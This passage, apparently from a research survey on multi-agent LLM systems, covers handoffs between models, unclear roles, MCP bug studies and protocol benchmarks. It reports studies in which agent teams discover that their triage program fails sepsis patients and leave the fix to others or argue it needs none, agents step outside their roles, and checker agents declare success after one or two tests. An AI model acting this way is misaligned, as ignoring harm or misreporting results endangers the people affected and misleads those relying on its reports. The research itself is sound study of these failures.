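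For the Claude pair, Ganz and colleagues found that restarting with the strong model was cheaper and solved more tasks than continuing with the full trace. Restarting solved 79.2% at $0.90, including the cost of the weak model's abandoned attempt, while continuing solved 69.2% at $1.61. The long inherited history made each of the strong model's steps 2.2 times as expensive as with a summary. Restarting also solved more than keeping the edited files without the trace, by 6.8 percentage points for Claude and 4 for GPT. The weak model's edits presumably cause that remaining gap, and rewriting the handoff message would not remove them.

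The result seems to conflict with KC and Budathoki's finding that a raw trace helps. The strength of the sender probably explains much of the difference. Devstral, which did worst of the three with the repository alone, gained most from Qwen's trace, much as the weaker models here gained from a stronger model's trace. KC and Budathoki also labelled the trace as another agent's history, whereas Ganz and colleagues passed it on as if the receiver had produced it. This may matter too, but when Ganz and colleagues told Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, its success rate rose by only about one point.

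The results also depend on the kind of task. When GPT-5.6 Luna began web research questions and Sol finished them, giving Sol the full trace let it recover 96% of its advantage over Luna, but cost more than starting again. When users revealed their requirements gradually over a conversation, Opus recovered 86% of its advantage over Haiku by taking over from it, since only the later model saw the whole request.

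### The argument for sharing everything

In June 2025, before these experiments existed, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an interview about the post, Yan compared splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone. For example, if two agents build a clone of the game Flappy Bird, one might produce a background that looks like Mario's world and the other a bird from a different game, because each knows only what the main agent told it. Yan proposed that every agent see the full trace of what the others had seen and done, not just a message about its own part.

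Yan pointed out that even this isn't enough when agents work at the same time. Each action involves small decisions about style or design that the agent doesn't state, and an agent can't read a decision that another agent hasn't made yet. Yan therefore preferred agents that work one after another, or a single agent.

Yan argued from experience and gave no measurements, but Liu's record relay now supports part of the argument, since a new agent with the full record lost nothing. The main drawback is length. In KC and Budathoki's study, the median opening prompt grew from about 10,000 characters with notes to 87,000 with a raw trace, and the longest reached 471,000. With the trace, the successor needed fewer steps, so it read less in total than with the repository alone, although Qwen read more than it did with notes. On longer tasks, the trace eventually exceeds what a model can take in. Cognition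 trained a separate model to choose which details to keep, which Yan described as a serious investment. Working in sequence is also slower than working in parallel. As the Claude results show, a strong model may do better without a weak one's history even when that history fits in the prompt.

Cognition (2026) revised its position in April with a second post by Yan, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. It now accepts a narrower class of systems, in which several agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded". *The Age of Async Agents*, a Latent Space interview with Yan and another developer, describes how one Devin agent usually divides up the work and gives each part to another agent on a separate machine. Letting the agents message each other freely had proved chaotic. This approach is quite a change from sharing every trace, because it prevents conflicts partly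 by giving the agents less to disagree about.

### What a better format can fix

A message format can prevent an omission if the sender knows the information or a program can look it up. For example, software can copy the changed files and the last test result into a handoff without relying on an agent's judgement. The format can also include a blocker's stop status, which the reviewer has already established. A format can also allow more space, which helped in Liu's worlds even though the ledger didn't.

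But agents can't record a rule that nobody has worked out, even if the ledger has a field for it. The ledger had a place for open questions, but an agent that didn't realise a lamp mattered had no reason to mention it there. Liu proposes storing the raw record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Liu says this uses storage rather than context. That is true for the agent that continues the work, but the summary writer still has to read the record, which may be too long to read in one pass.

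A format could support this procedure by including a link to the record. The link would be useful only if the sender had to keep the record and let the writer of the next summary open it. A2A doesn't currently guarantee this, since a server may return less of a task's history than the client asks for. A company may also have good reasons not to show another company its agent's trace.

Bad unfinished work also raises the question of whether to continue it at all. Even with a more complete handoff message, the Claude agents would still have inherited the weaker model's edits. A protocol could require the sender to preserve the original task and a clean copy of the files so that the receiver can start again, but somebody would still have to decide when that is worthwhile. For the Claude pair, this may depend on how hard the task is. On the small set of hardest tasks, handing over a summary or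 only the edited files cost less than using the stronger model from the start, but solved fewer tasks.

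## Experiments on unclear roles

When an agent inherits bad work, somebody has to decide whether to keep it or start again, and in a team that depends on the agents' roles. A role is a set of duties, powers and information: what an agent has to get done, what it may do to achieve that, and what it can see. Roles can go wrong in three ways, as the online shop from the refund example shows:

- Nobody has the duty. The support agent assumes that the payments agent checks for earlier refunds on the same order, and the payments agent assumes the reverse. A customer who complains twice gets paid twice.
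- Two agents have the duty. Both agents email the customer about the refund, and the two emails give different arrival dates.
- The agent with the duty lacks the power or information to fulfil it. A fraud agent has to stop suspicious refunds, but it can't hold a payment, or it learns of each payment only after the money has gone.

### Duplicated work

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes subagents duplicating each other's work. A lead agent splits a user's question into parts, and subagents research them in parallel. At first, the lead could give instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

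Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The source is an engineering report, not an experiment. It doesn't state how often subagents duplicated work before or after the change, and it describes many other changes to the same system.

Software could check that each delegation contains all four items. But two complete delegations can still assign overlapping work, so they also need to be compared. The lead is in the best position to do this because it wrote them all.

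Researchers have measured a related problem called role overstepping. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) defines it as behaviour that falls within the responsibilities in another agent's role instructions. This definition doesn't distinguish agents that disobey their instructions from agents whose instructions overlap. If the programmer and the tester are both told to run the tests, a programmer that runs them counts as overstepping even though it is following its own instructions.

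Overstepping may also do less harm than its frequency suggests. *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity* (2026) fine-tuned the models in ChatDev, the simulated software company, to stay in their roles. With Qwen, the overstepping rate fell from 46.4% to 8.4%, but task success rose only from 67.7% to 69.1%. With Llama, overstepping fell from 43.4% to 0.2% and success rose from 61.7% to 67.6%.

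### A team in which nobody owns safety

An unassigned duty is harder to spot in a trace because the trace contains no action to label. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues studied this problem in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) by giving the same task to one agent and to a team of nine running on the same model.

The agents' main task is to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They get 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers test the program on 100 others, 28 of which are sepsis cases. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of the cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It can't do both, because the budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 patients. The agents know both goals and have to choose between them.

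In the team, a project manager divides the program into eight modules and assigns each to a coder, and the coders can't message each other. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of them, the team's programs caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

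They then tried several changes to the team:

- a group chat for all nine agents
- review of each module before completion, by dedicated reviewers, by the other coders or by the manager, with or without an instruction to consider the safety of the whole system
- a safety lead, a coder with responsibility for the safety of the finished program and permission to change any file
- responsibility for safety shared by all coders, or held by the manager, to whom coders had to report concerns
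- a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work and shared with every coder

This table shows how many percentage points more of the sepsis cases the programs caught than those of the unchanged team:

| Model | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 | 59.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
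| Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 | 34.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| All five | 12.5 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 24.1 |

Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable change. No form of review, including mutual critique, closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to test the whole system for safety.

A higher score isn't always better, because a program that treats everyone catches every case but costs $4,000 per patient. Of all runs, 31% caught every case. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore aimed to match the single agent's score, not to beat it. With Sonnet 4.6, the team already scored almost as well as the single agent, yet adding a safety lead raised the team's score by 15.9 points. The lead therefore seems to make a team more cautious as well as making up for what was lost by dividing the work. To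 allow for this, they also ran a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, and used the range between the two single agents' scores as their target.

Making everyone responsible didn't solve the problem either. Each coder could still assume that another would run the full test. Giving the responsibility to the manager also failed, perhaps because the manager had no tools for editing files and depended on reports from coders who might never have run the finished program. The safety lead received a duty and a permission together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

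### Measuring diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. They had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read every agent's transcript and record whether the agent had

1. tested the complete program on real data
2. seen it fail patients
3. tried to fix the problem
4. left the fixing to another agent
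5. argued that the problem didn't need fixing

The annotating model had to quote evidence from the transcript for each behaviour it recorded. An agent that saw the problem but showed none of the last three behaviours was counted as ignoring it. In the unchanged teams, at least one agent saw the program fail patients in an average of 27% of runs. Teams running on Mythos Preview tested the program less often than the single agent, discovered harm less often and, when they discovered it, were less likely to try to fix it.

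They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage remained among runs with the same record of testing, discovery and attempted repair. Over 1,054 runs, the single agent's advantage over the team shrank from 24.1 points to 3.9, and the safety lead's from 26.4 to 6.4. The safety document's advantage hardly changed, from 15.2 to 14.4. The document didn't make agents test more, but it probably made the coders choose more cautiously within their own modules.

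This is good but not conclusive evidence for diffusion of responsibility. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so another factor could have influenced both the testing and the score. The annotating model also received each run's result before reading the transcripts, which may have affected its annotations despite the rule about quotations.

The explanation worked less well on a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. The single agent's safety score was 12.4 points higher than the team's. The lead and document together recovered 8.5 points, but the lead alone recovered only 1.5. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 16% of the gap, and discovery was rare, occurring in 7% of the unchanged teams' runs. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but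 the smallest here, at 3 points, so a developer can't predict from one task how a team will do on another.

In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, a judge model rated teams' proposals as less ethical than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ratings above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised them further. The gaps were smaller for most of the other models. All the models came from Anthropic, so the pattern may differ for other developers' models.

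Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned module can be sensible, because an agent that exceeds its instructions can also do harm. The same model acted on the problem more often when it worked alone, so the failure isn't simply a lack of ability. Every coder could do its assigned part and the team could still produce a program that discharged most of the sick patients, which counts as a fault in how the team was organized under the test used for the refund schema.

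### Changing the structure of a team

A team differs from a single agent in many ways, including how much text its agents read and write. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to isolate the effect of structure. They had Claude Opus 4.6 use five structures to estimate the probability of each of 100 events from the betting site Polymarket. The model, tools, questions, shared parts of the prompts and maximum length of each reply stayed the same. Web search was off, but the agents could see past market prices.

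The role-specific instructions and total computation varied. The paper's introduction lists the token budget per question as held constant, but average use ranged from about 15,000 to 55,000 tokens. The experiment therefore compares combinations of structure, role instructions and computation.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better:

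| Structure | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of researcher, analyst and forecaster | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Three independent agents, answers averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Planner with three specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Debate over two rounds | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

The market's prices scored 0.152, slightly better than any of the teams. None of the ten pairwise differences was statistically significant in a standard test. The best-supported finding is that requiring agreement made forecasts worse, but Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming it would take 400 to 500 questions. The planner with specialists did about as well as three agents with no division of labour, but cost three times as much. Pitre and colleagues similarly found no detectable benefit from explicit roles.

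Individual questions suggest how a team's structure can produce an error. Four teams gave Renate Reinsve an 83% to 87% chance of a Best Actress nomination, which she received, but the team whose agents had to agree gave her 35%. On a bet about an American football game, four teams answered 50% because they had no useful information. The pipeline answered 25%, and the bet won. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute the pipeline's error to its last agent having to turn the earlier agents' analysis into a forecast even when that analysis had little support. They chose these questions because the teams disagreed most on them, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

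Dividing work by job title may also create so many handoffs that it isn't worthwhile. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* mentions an experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, in which the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends dividing work by the information it requires, so that the agent that writes a feature also writes its tests. It makes an exception for a separate agent that checks finished work, but warns that such agents tend to declare success after one or two tests. Anthropic offers this as practical advice and gives no details of the experiment.

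### Does a role belong to the protocol?

A developer can put a role definition in one agent's instructions or in rules that all the agents share. The model may read the same words either way, as with the sentence "amounts are in cents". We can distinguish the two cases by asking whether a repair changes only how one agent behaves or gives the other agents something they can rely on.

Fine-tuning ChatDev's models was a repair to the agents, because it didn't change how they divided the work. Cemri and colleagues rewrote prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation. Although this was a change to the prompts, it was closer to a protocol repair, because it gave both agents the same rule for when a conversation was over.

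The number of prompts changed is a poor guide to how clearly a job is assigned. Telling all eight coders that they were responsible for safety changed every coder's prompt but gave none of them reason to expect a particular colleague to run the test. Naming a safety lead required only an instruction to the manager, who gave the job to one coder. All the coders could already edit files in the shared workspace, so the lead gained a duty and permission to carry it out, but no new technical ability.

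The safety lead is part of the protocol only if the project's shared rules assign the duty to that role. Suppose the developer replaces the coder serving as safety lead with an agent from another company. Under shared rules, the new agent takes over the duty, and the others still know whom to tell about a problem. The duty is lost if only the old coder's instructions mentioned it. In Sun and colleagues' handoffs, the approvals left to "whoever comes next" were not assigned to any specific role.

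This suggests dividing the role definition between the protocol and the agent's own instructions. The protocol should state who has a duty, what that agent may do to fulfil it and how others can reach it, because other agents plan around these facts. The agent's own instructions can cover the method. A2A's Agent Card covers only part of what the protocol should state, since it lists an agent's skills but not its duties to a particular team. Companies that connect their agents through A2A therefore have to agree on duties separately.

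The online shop's shared rules should state that the payments agent rejects a second refund for the same order, because the support agent will approve refunds assuming that another part of the system checks for duplicates. With that rule in place, the payments agent is at fault if it refunds an order twice. The company that built the payments agent can decide how it looks up earlier refunds, provided the agent can see them.

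## Bug reports and developer surveys

Bug reports come closer to showing what goes wrong in software that people use every day than the experiments on handoffs and roles, which used tasks that researchers had designed. Most open-source projects keep a public list of issues on the code-hosting site GitHub, where users describe problems and developers discuss the causes and link to the fixes. In 2026, two research groups sorted such issues for MCP servers, and a third did so for multi-agent projects.

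### What breaks in MCP servers

Owotogbe and colleagues began with 473 actively maintained server projects and chose the 200 with the most fault reports. Several rounds of filtering left 833 discussions, from at most 177 projects, that each confirmed a runtime fault, meaning a defect that appears while the server is running. Two people coded every discussion and arrived at 11 categories with 27 subcategories.

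| Category | Discussions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 192 | 23.0% | A payment company's server doesn't offer its tools for handling disputes, so no agent can find them |
| Data and schema | 147 | 17.6% | A reply lacks fields that the tool's output schema requires |
| State and configuration | 143 | 17.2% | A server ignores a setting because another component overrides it |
| The other eight together | 351 | 42.1% | A server prints ordinary text into the channel reserved for MCP messages |

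The last example is a clear implementation fault. The MCP specification allows a server running on the user's own machine to write only valid messages to its standard output, so printing a status line there violates the specification.

Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, analysed 407 issues from servers written in Python and gave them 419 labels:

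| Where the fault lies | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Between the server and its tools | 133 | 31.7% |
| Between the server and the host | 120 | 28.6% |
| The server's own set-up | 115 | 27.4% |
| Documentation | 29 | 6.9% |
| General programming | 22 | 5.3% |

They conclude that MCP faults cluster at the boundaries between components. They classify each fault by where it arises or where somebody would repair it, which is close to how "fault" was used for the kettle refund.

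But a fault at a boundary needn't involve the protocol. The set-up category includes 49 labels for missing or incompatible software packages and 21 for differences between operating systems, mostly on Windows. Many of the faults between server and host are wrong file paths or badly formatted settings. The labels that most clearly describe a disagreement over the form of a message or declaration cover parameter schemas (14), argument parsing (7), tools that a server registers or exposes wrongly (19), response formats (7) and mismatched connections (13). They total 60 labels, or 14%. The figure is rough because some of the other labels could also count.

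Small projects hardly appear in either study. Owotogbe and colleagues excluded projects with fewer than five contributors or fewer than 100 commits (recorded changes to the code). Taraghi and colleagues found 13,555 projects with an MCP server but kept only 470 after removing unpopular ones and those without recent closed issues. A server that one person wrote quickly may fail in other ways, and its users may never report the failures.

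### A valid reply with the wrong content

Owotogbe and colleagues also found servers that did the wrong thing but returned a well-formed reply reporting success. They don't give a count, but they describe some cases. In one, a server let an agent look up stored notes by path. Paths written with a hyphen worked, but the same kind of path written with an underscore returned an empty result, even though matching notes existed. An agent would reasonably conclude that there were no notes.

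The travel assistant could have the same problem. Suppose its flight search misreads a date and returns "0 flights" with `isError` set to false. The reply fits the schema and repeats the right id. Nobody sees an error, and the agent tells the user that there are no flights to Springfield that day.

These faults need different fixes. MCP has a way to report that a tool has failed, so a server that reports success after a failure is misusing the protocol. The underscore lookup has to be fixed in the server, because MCP has no rule about underscores in a server's own paths. In another case, a language-model service returned an empty value, which the interface allowed, and the receiving code failed because it was written to expect text every time. Either the receiving code should have handled empty values or the interface should not have allowed them.

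Owotogbe and colleagues compare such cases to "gray failures", in which a distributed system looks healthy but gives poor service. They recommend tests that check the content of replies instead of waiting for a crash. Their own data has the same problem, because people can report only the failures they notice, and an incomplete answer, unlike a crash, may pass unnoticed. Taraghi and colleagues assigned only 5 of their 419 labels to tools that recorded a success without having the intended effect.

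Developer surveys give some idea of what public issues miss. Taraghi and colleagues surveyed 41 people who work with MCP. The most widely encountered fault, reported by 67%, was in handling tool responses, which accounts for only 18 labels (4%) in the issues. Failures in calling or running a tool account for 63 labels (15%), but only 53% of respondents had encountered them. This is weak evidence that bug trackers undercount bad replies, because the survey asked whether people had ever encountered a fault, not how often, and "response handling" also includes overlong replies and unhelpful error messages.

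In Owotogbe and colleagues' survey of 55 server developers, 73% had encountered faults in running tools, 67% faults in passing on the results, and 60% badly structured messages. The paper reports that respondents had encountered an average of 20 of the 27 subcategories, but its table of results implies about 12. The figure of 20 may be an average out of the survey's original 45 items, which the researchers later merged. Only about 5% of the people invited responded, and developers who had struggled with MCP may have been more likely to do so.

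### How many issues are about communication?

For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects, including AutoGen, CrewAI and ChatDev. A language model selected the issues that seemed to concern multi-agent behaviour, and a manual check reduced these to 944. Each issue was assigned to one of 17 categories.

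The category "communication issue" contains 2.6% of them, or 25 issues. In the annotated runs behind MAST, by contrast, inter-agent misalignment received 32.3% of the labels. Much of the gap comes from definitions. Rehman and colleagues put 62 issues about coordination and handoffs under "orchestration and execution", their largest category. Under "memory and state" they put 42 in which agents lost shared context and 36 in which agents saw different versions of the same state. The share therefore depends on what we count:

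| Counted as communication | Issues | Share of 944 |
|---|---|---|
| The communication category alone | 25 | 2.6% |
| Also coordination and handoffs | 87 | 9.2% |
| Also lost context and inconsistent state | 165 | 17.5% |

The last row overcounts, because some of its faults lie in how a program stores information rather than in how agents exchange it. But 125 of the 944 issues are feature requests, which aren't failures, and excluding them raises the middle figure to 10.6%.

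That is close to the share of MAST labels (just under 12%) for information that failed to reach another agent or that the receiver didn't use. The match is probably a coincidence, because people who read traces record when an agent should have asked a question and didn't, while a developer who sees the same thing is more likely to rewrite a prompt than to file a bug report against the framework. ChatDev, one of the frameworks whose runs MAST analyzed, accounts for only 6 of the 944 issues.

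Rehman and colleagues could identify a cause for only 57% of the issues. Communication problems make up 37 of the 540 causes (6.9%), and workflow problems make up 159. But one bug can easily fit both categories, because a handoff in which data goes missing counts as a workflow problem and a handoff after which the receiving agent can't continue counts as a communication problem.

### CrewAI issue 2606: a dictionary instead of a string

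In CrewAI, a manager agent can give work to other agents by calling a delegation tool. The tool's schema expects strings, meaning plain text. According to Rehman and colleagues, a developer reported in issue 2606 that the manager was sending dictionaries, which are sets of labelled fields. With the online shop's agents, such a call might look like this:

```json
{"coworker": "payments agent",
 "task": {"action": "refund", "order": "A-1093"}}
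```

A schema that requires `task` to be a string would reject this call but accept `"task": "Refund order A-1093"`. Both versions contain the same information, and a person would understand either.

In the five-way scheme used earlier for the refund, this is closest to an Impl-Fail, because the manager violated the schema. The obvious repair is to correct the manager's instructions or use a model that follows schemas more reliably. Alternatively, the framework could convert the dictionary to text before checking it, or the schema could accept both forms. The developer who reported the problem proposed enforcing a JSON message format, which would change the rules for every agent that delegates work.

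The best repair depends on how many other models make the same mistake, which the case description omits. If only one model makes it, that model is the problem. If most models send a dictionary whenever a task has several parts, the schema is clear but fits its users poorly, and changing it once would take less work than correcting every manager.

The case also shows how uncertain the category counts are. Rehman and colleagues use issue 2606 as their opening example of an orchestration issue but later list it as a tool issue. It would also fit their communication category, which includes messages between agents that violate an expected format.

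### PraisonAI issue 795: a message recorded too late

The second case has nothing to do with formats. In PraisonAI, another multi-agent framework, a user asked for something, one agent handed over to another, and the second agent had no task to work on. From the explanation that Rehman and colleagues quote, we can reconstruct the order of events:

1. The user sends a request to the first agent.
2. The first agent's model reads the request and calls the handoff tool.
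3. The second agent takes over, using the chat history as it stands.
4. The framework adds the user's request to the history.

By step 4 it is too late. The repair is to record the request before the first model runs.

Neither agent did anything wrong. The first made a handoff it was allowed to make, and the second never received the latest message. A more capable second agent could at best have asked the user to repeat the request. A stricter schema wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because a history can be valid without the latest message.

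The fault lies in what Holzmann calls the procedure rules. If PraisonAI's documentation states that the receiving agent gets the user's latest message, this is an implementation fault. If no document specifies the order, the specification has a gap, and another program that copied the design could repeat the error. Developers often don't write such a rule down within a single framework because the same team controls both ends of the handoff, but two companies that connect their agents can't rely on such shared control.

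The bug report is better evidence here than the trace alone, because its author had looked at the code and found the step that came too late. Someone who had only the trace might have labelled this failure as an agent withholding information or failing to ask.

### Tool descriptions that mislead agents

Researchers can inspect the descriptions of MCP tools directly, without waiting for somebody to notice a failure and report it.

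*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect on an agent's work. ("Smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of poor quality.) The study examined 856 tools on 103 servers. According to a summary in MCP Playground Online's *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken*, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect, and 56% didn't clearly state what the tool was for. Fuller descriptions raised agents' task completion rate by a median of 5.85 percentage points, though the summary adds that simply making a description longer can make things worse.

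A gain of about six points is worth some editing, but it is small next to a defect rate of 97%. Many of these defects must be harmless in practice, presumably because a model can guess a tool's purpose from its name and parameters. The defect rate is therefore a poor guide to how often tool descriptions cause failures.

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 10,831 servers and found that 3,449 explained at least some parameters wrongly and 3,093 lacked descriptions of what a tool returns. They then altered descriptions and measured which tools the models selected. Stating the tool's function properly had the largest effect (11.6%), followed by accuracy (8.8%). When several servers did the same job, one whose description met all the study's standards was chosen 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%.

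This shows that the wording of a description can decide which company's tool gets used. Suppliers therefore have a reason to write descriptions that appeal to a model, whether or not they are the most accurate. It doesn't show that agents did better work, because the competing servers were equivalent by design.

A tool's description can also be clear but wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared tool descriptions with the underlying code in 2,214 servers and found that 775 (35%) had at least one tool whose description didn't match its code. In about a quarter of these mismatches, the tool had side effects that the description didn't mention. For example, a tool described as checking a fare might also reserve the seat, so an agent that used it as described to compare ten fares would also make ten reservations.

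Here the description is a small specification that the server's developer wrote, and the program doesn't follow it. Whether to change the text or the code depends on what the developer intended. If the description had been vague about reservations, only the text would need fixing.

Error messages are also free text that a model has to act on. Xu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, reports that stronger models cope worse with unclear messages than weaker models do.

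### What a fix in one server can show

Both studies of MCP servers counted only defects in server code, so they had no category for a fault in the specification. An issue that developers closed by changing their server could still have come from a gap in the protocol. If MCP left some point open and twenty teams each guessed what to do, ten might guess wrong. The bug trackers would then show ten implementation faults, all repaired, but the specification would still have the gap and the next team would have to guess too.

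MCP's former opening handshake may be an example. Owotogbe and colleagues found servers that started work before they were ready, disagreed with clients about versions or failed to send a required notification. No single step accounted for most of these faults, so they suggested that the start-up sequence itself was unstable. One project had dealt with a similar problem by making the program wait until it was ready. Servers that adopt the July 2026 revision can no longer get those steps wrong, but they can make new mistakes with the version data in each request.

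The old rules may have been clear but hard to follow, so removing the handshake doesn't prove that they were unclear. Problems can also be fixed between the server and the specification, in the shared software kits that most developers build on. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that these kits check message ids and tool inputs automatically, which would prevent the same mistake in many servers at once.

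The existing categories sort bugs by component or symptom, so researchers can't use them to tell whether an unclear rule or a careless team caused a bug. For that, researchers would have to match each bug to the sentence of the specification that applied at the time, then check whether independent teams had misread the same sentence.

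## Benchmarks that compare protocols on the same task

Bug reports come from projects with different tasks, models and developers, so it's hard to tell how much the protocol contributed to any given bug. A benchmark can hold these fixed. Researchers run the same agents on the same task with each protocol and compare how often the agents succeed, how long they take, how much text they send and how well they recover when part of the system fails. This is the protocol half of the substitution test described earlier for the refund schema.

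A benchmark can only run a protocol through a library (ready-made code that implements it), in a particular version, with particular settings, on a particular machine. Any of these could explain a difference between two runs.

### ProtocolBench

Du, Su and colleagues (2026), in *ProtocolBench*, compared A2A with three other protocols:

- ACP (Agent Communication Protocol), IBM's protocol built on ordinary web requests
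- ANP (Agent Network Protocol), which gives agents verifiable identities and encrypts messages from end to end
- Agora, in which agents choose a written procedure for an exchange and refer to it by a code computed from its text

The researchers wrote the agents for each scenario once and replaced only the code that connected them to the protocol. Every agent ran on the model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with the same prompts and hardware. In one scenario, a planner set up a team of agents to answer questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. In another, a coordinator divided 1,000 simple questions among four workers. In the third, eight agents in a ring searched fragments of documents for answers while the researchers shut down three of them every two minutes.

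| | A2A | ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, quality from 1 to 5 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 2.33 |
| GAIA, success score | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| 1,000 questions, total minutes | 40.45 | 40.28 | 47.38 | 54.97 |
| 1,000 questions, mean seconds each | 9.70 | 9.66 | 11.36 | 13.14 |
| Shutdowns, answer rate afterwards as a share of the rate before | 98.9% | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.3% |
| Shutdowns, seconds to recover | 8.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

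Agora took 36.5% longer than ACP to finish the 1,000 questions. The time per question reflects the same difference, since four workers who each need 9.66 seconds per question will finish 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Du and colleagues also set out to measure message volume, but their results include no figures for it.

A fourth scenario tested security. Agora passed all five checks, but Du and colleagues had configured it with strict encryption settings, so the result reflects those settings at least as much as the protocol.

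The comparison between A2A and ACP matters less now. In *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, Blair and Segal (2025) announced that ACP was merging into A2A and that the ACP team would wind down active development.

### Where the extra seconds came from

Agora took 3.48 seconds longer per question than ACP. Du and colleagues also timed how long it took to convert messages into each protocol's format. With four workers, Agora's conversion was only about 4 milliseconds slower, so the format explains almost none of the gap. They attribute the rest to Agora's selection of procedures and to ANP's encryption and sessions, but they didn't time those separately. A delay of several seconds looks more like an extra model call or a wait before a retry, either of which could come from the library or from the researchers' own connecting code.

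The response times for individual questions also suggest that the runs differed in more than the protocol. ACP's fastest answer took 6.88 seconds and ANP's took 0.24. A protocol can't make the same model answer nearly 30 times faster, so some of the ANP requests probably involved less work, perhaps because they failed early or returned very little.

Du and colleagues repeated the test with two other models and report that the order of the protocols stayed the same. But the delays they report for this test range from about 0.1 to 4 milliseconds, far too short for a language model to answer. These delays match the times for converting messages, so the repeated test doesn't show that the differences of several seconds hold for other models.

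The GAIA scores are even harder to interpret. Du and colleagues attribute A2A's lead to its light messages and simple turn-taking, which might save a little time but wouldn't obviously make answers more accurate. Lost messages or expired time limits could make them less accurate. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and the two measures rank the protocols differently, with ANP last for quality and second for success.

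For the shutdown scenario, the paper's main text states that each protocol kept its own way of retrying failed messages and reconnecting, but an appendix states that the researchers turned these off and handled recovery the same way for all four. If the appendix is right, the benchmark didn't test the protocols' own recovery, which would help explain why all four recovered in about 8 seconds. The answer rates were below 15% even before the shutdowns, and the prompt told agents to report an answer as found if their fragment shared any word with the question. Du and colleagues therefore treat the rate as a sign that messages still got through, not as a measure of correctness.

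Another result from Du and colleagues suggests how much the surrounding software matters. They built ProtocolRouter, a program that chooses a protocol for each job. In the shutdown scenario it chose A2A, and the system recovered in 6.55 seconds, compared with 8.00 seconds for A2A without the router. Both runs used A2A, so the protocol can't explain the difference, which Du and colleagues present as an 18.1% improvement from routing. The difference is also much larger than any difference in recovery time between the four protocols.

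### The cost of a single exchange

Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) measured delay in more detail in *The Cost of a Hop*, comparing A2A with the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP). The standards body Ecma International (2025) published NLIP in December 2025. It defines an envelope that can carry plain language, structured data or other content. Sinha and Das also helped write a paper presenting the NLIP standard.

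Their system takes a spoken question, already transcribed, and passes it to an agent that uses a language model to pick relevant communities on the website Reddit. That agent passes its choice to another, which searches them. The handoff to the search agent needs no model call, so nearly all of its delay is overhead. Sinha and colleagues timed it on three Apple computers, using NLIP's reference software and two A2A libraries for the programming language Python:

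| Average delay in milliseconds | M2 Pro | M1 | M3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLIP | 7.9 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| A2A, official library | 66.1 | 68.8 | 31.5 |
| A2A, python-a2a library | 32.2 | 30.8 | 35.2 |

NLIP was 8.4 and 9.6 times as fast as the official A2A library on two of the machines, and about 4 times as fast on the third. But the language model took up most of the total time, which averaged 778 milliseconds with NLIP, 781 with python-a2a and 859 with the official A2A library. A user wouldn't notice the difference, though it could add up in a system whose agents exchange thousands of very small messages.

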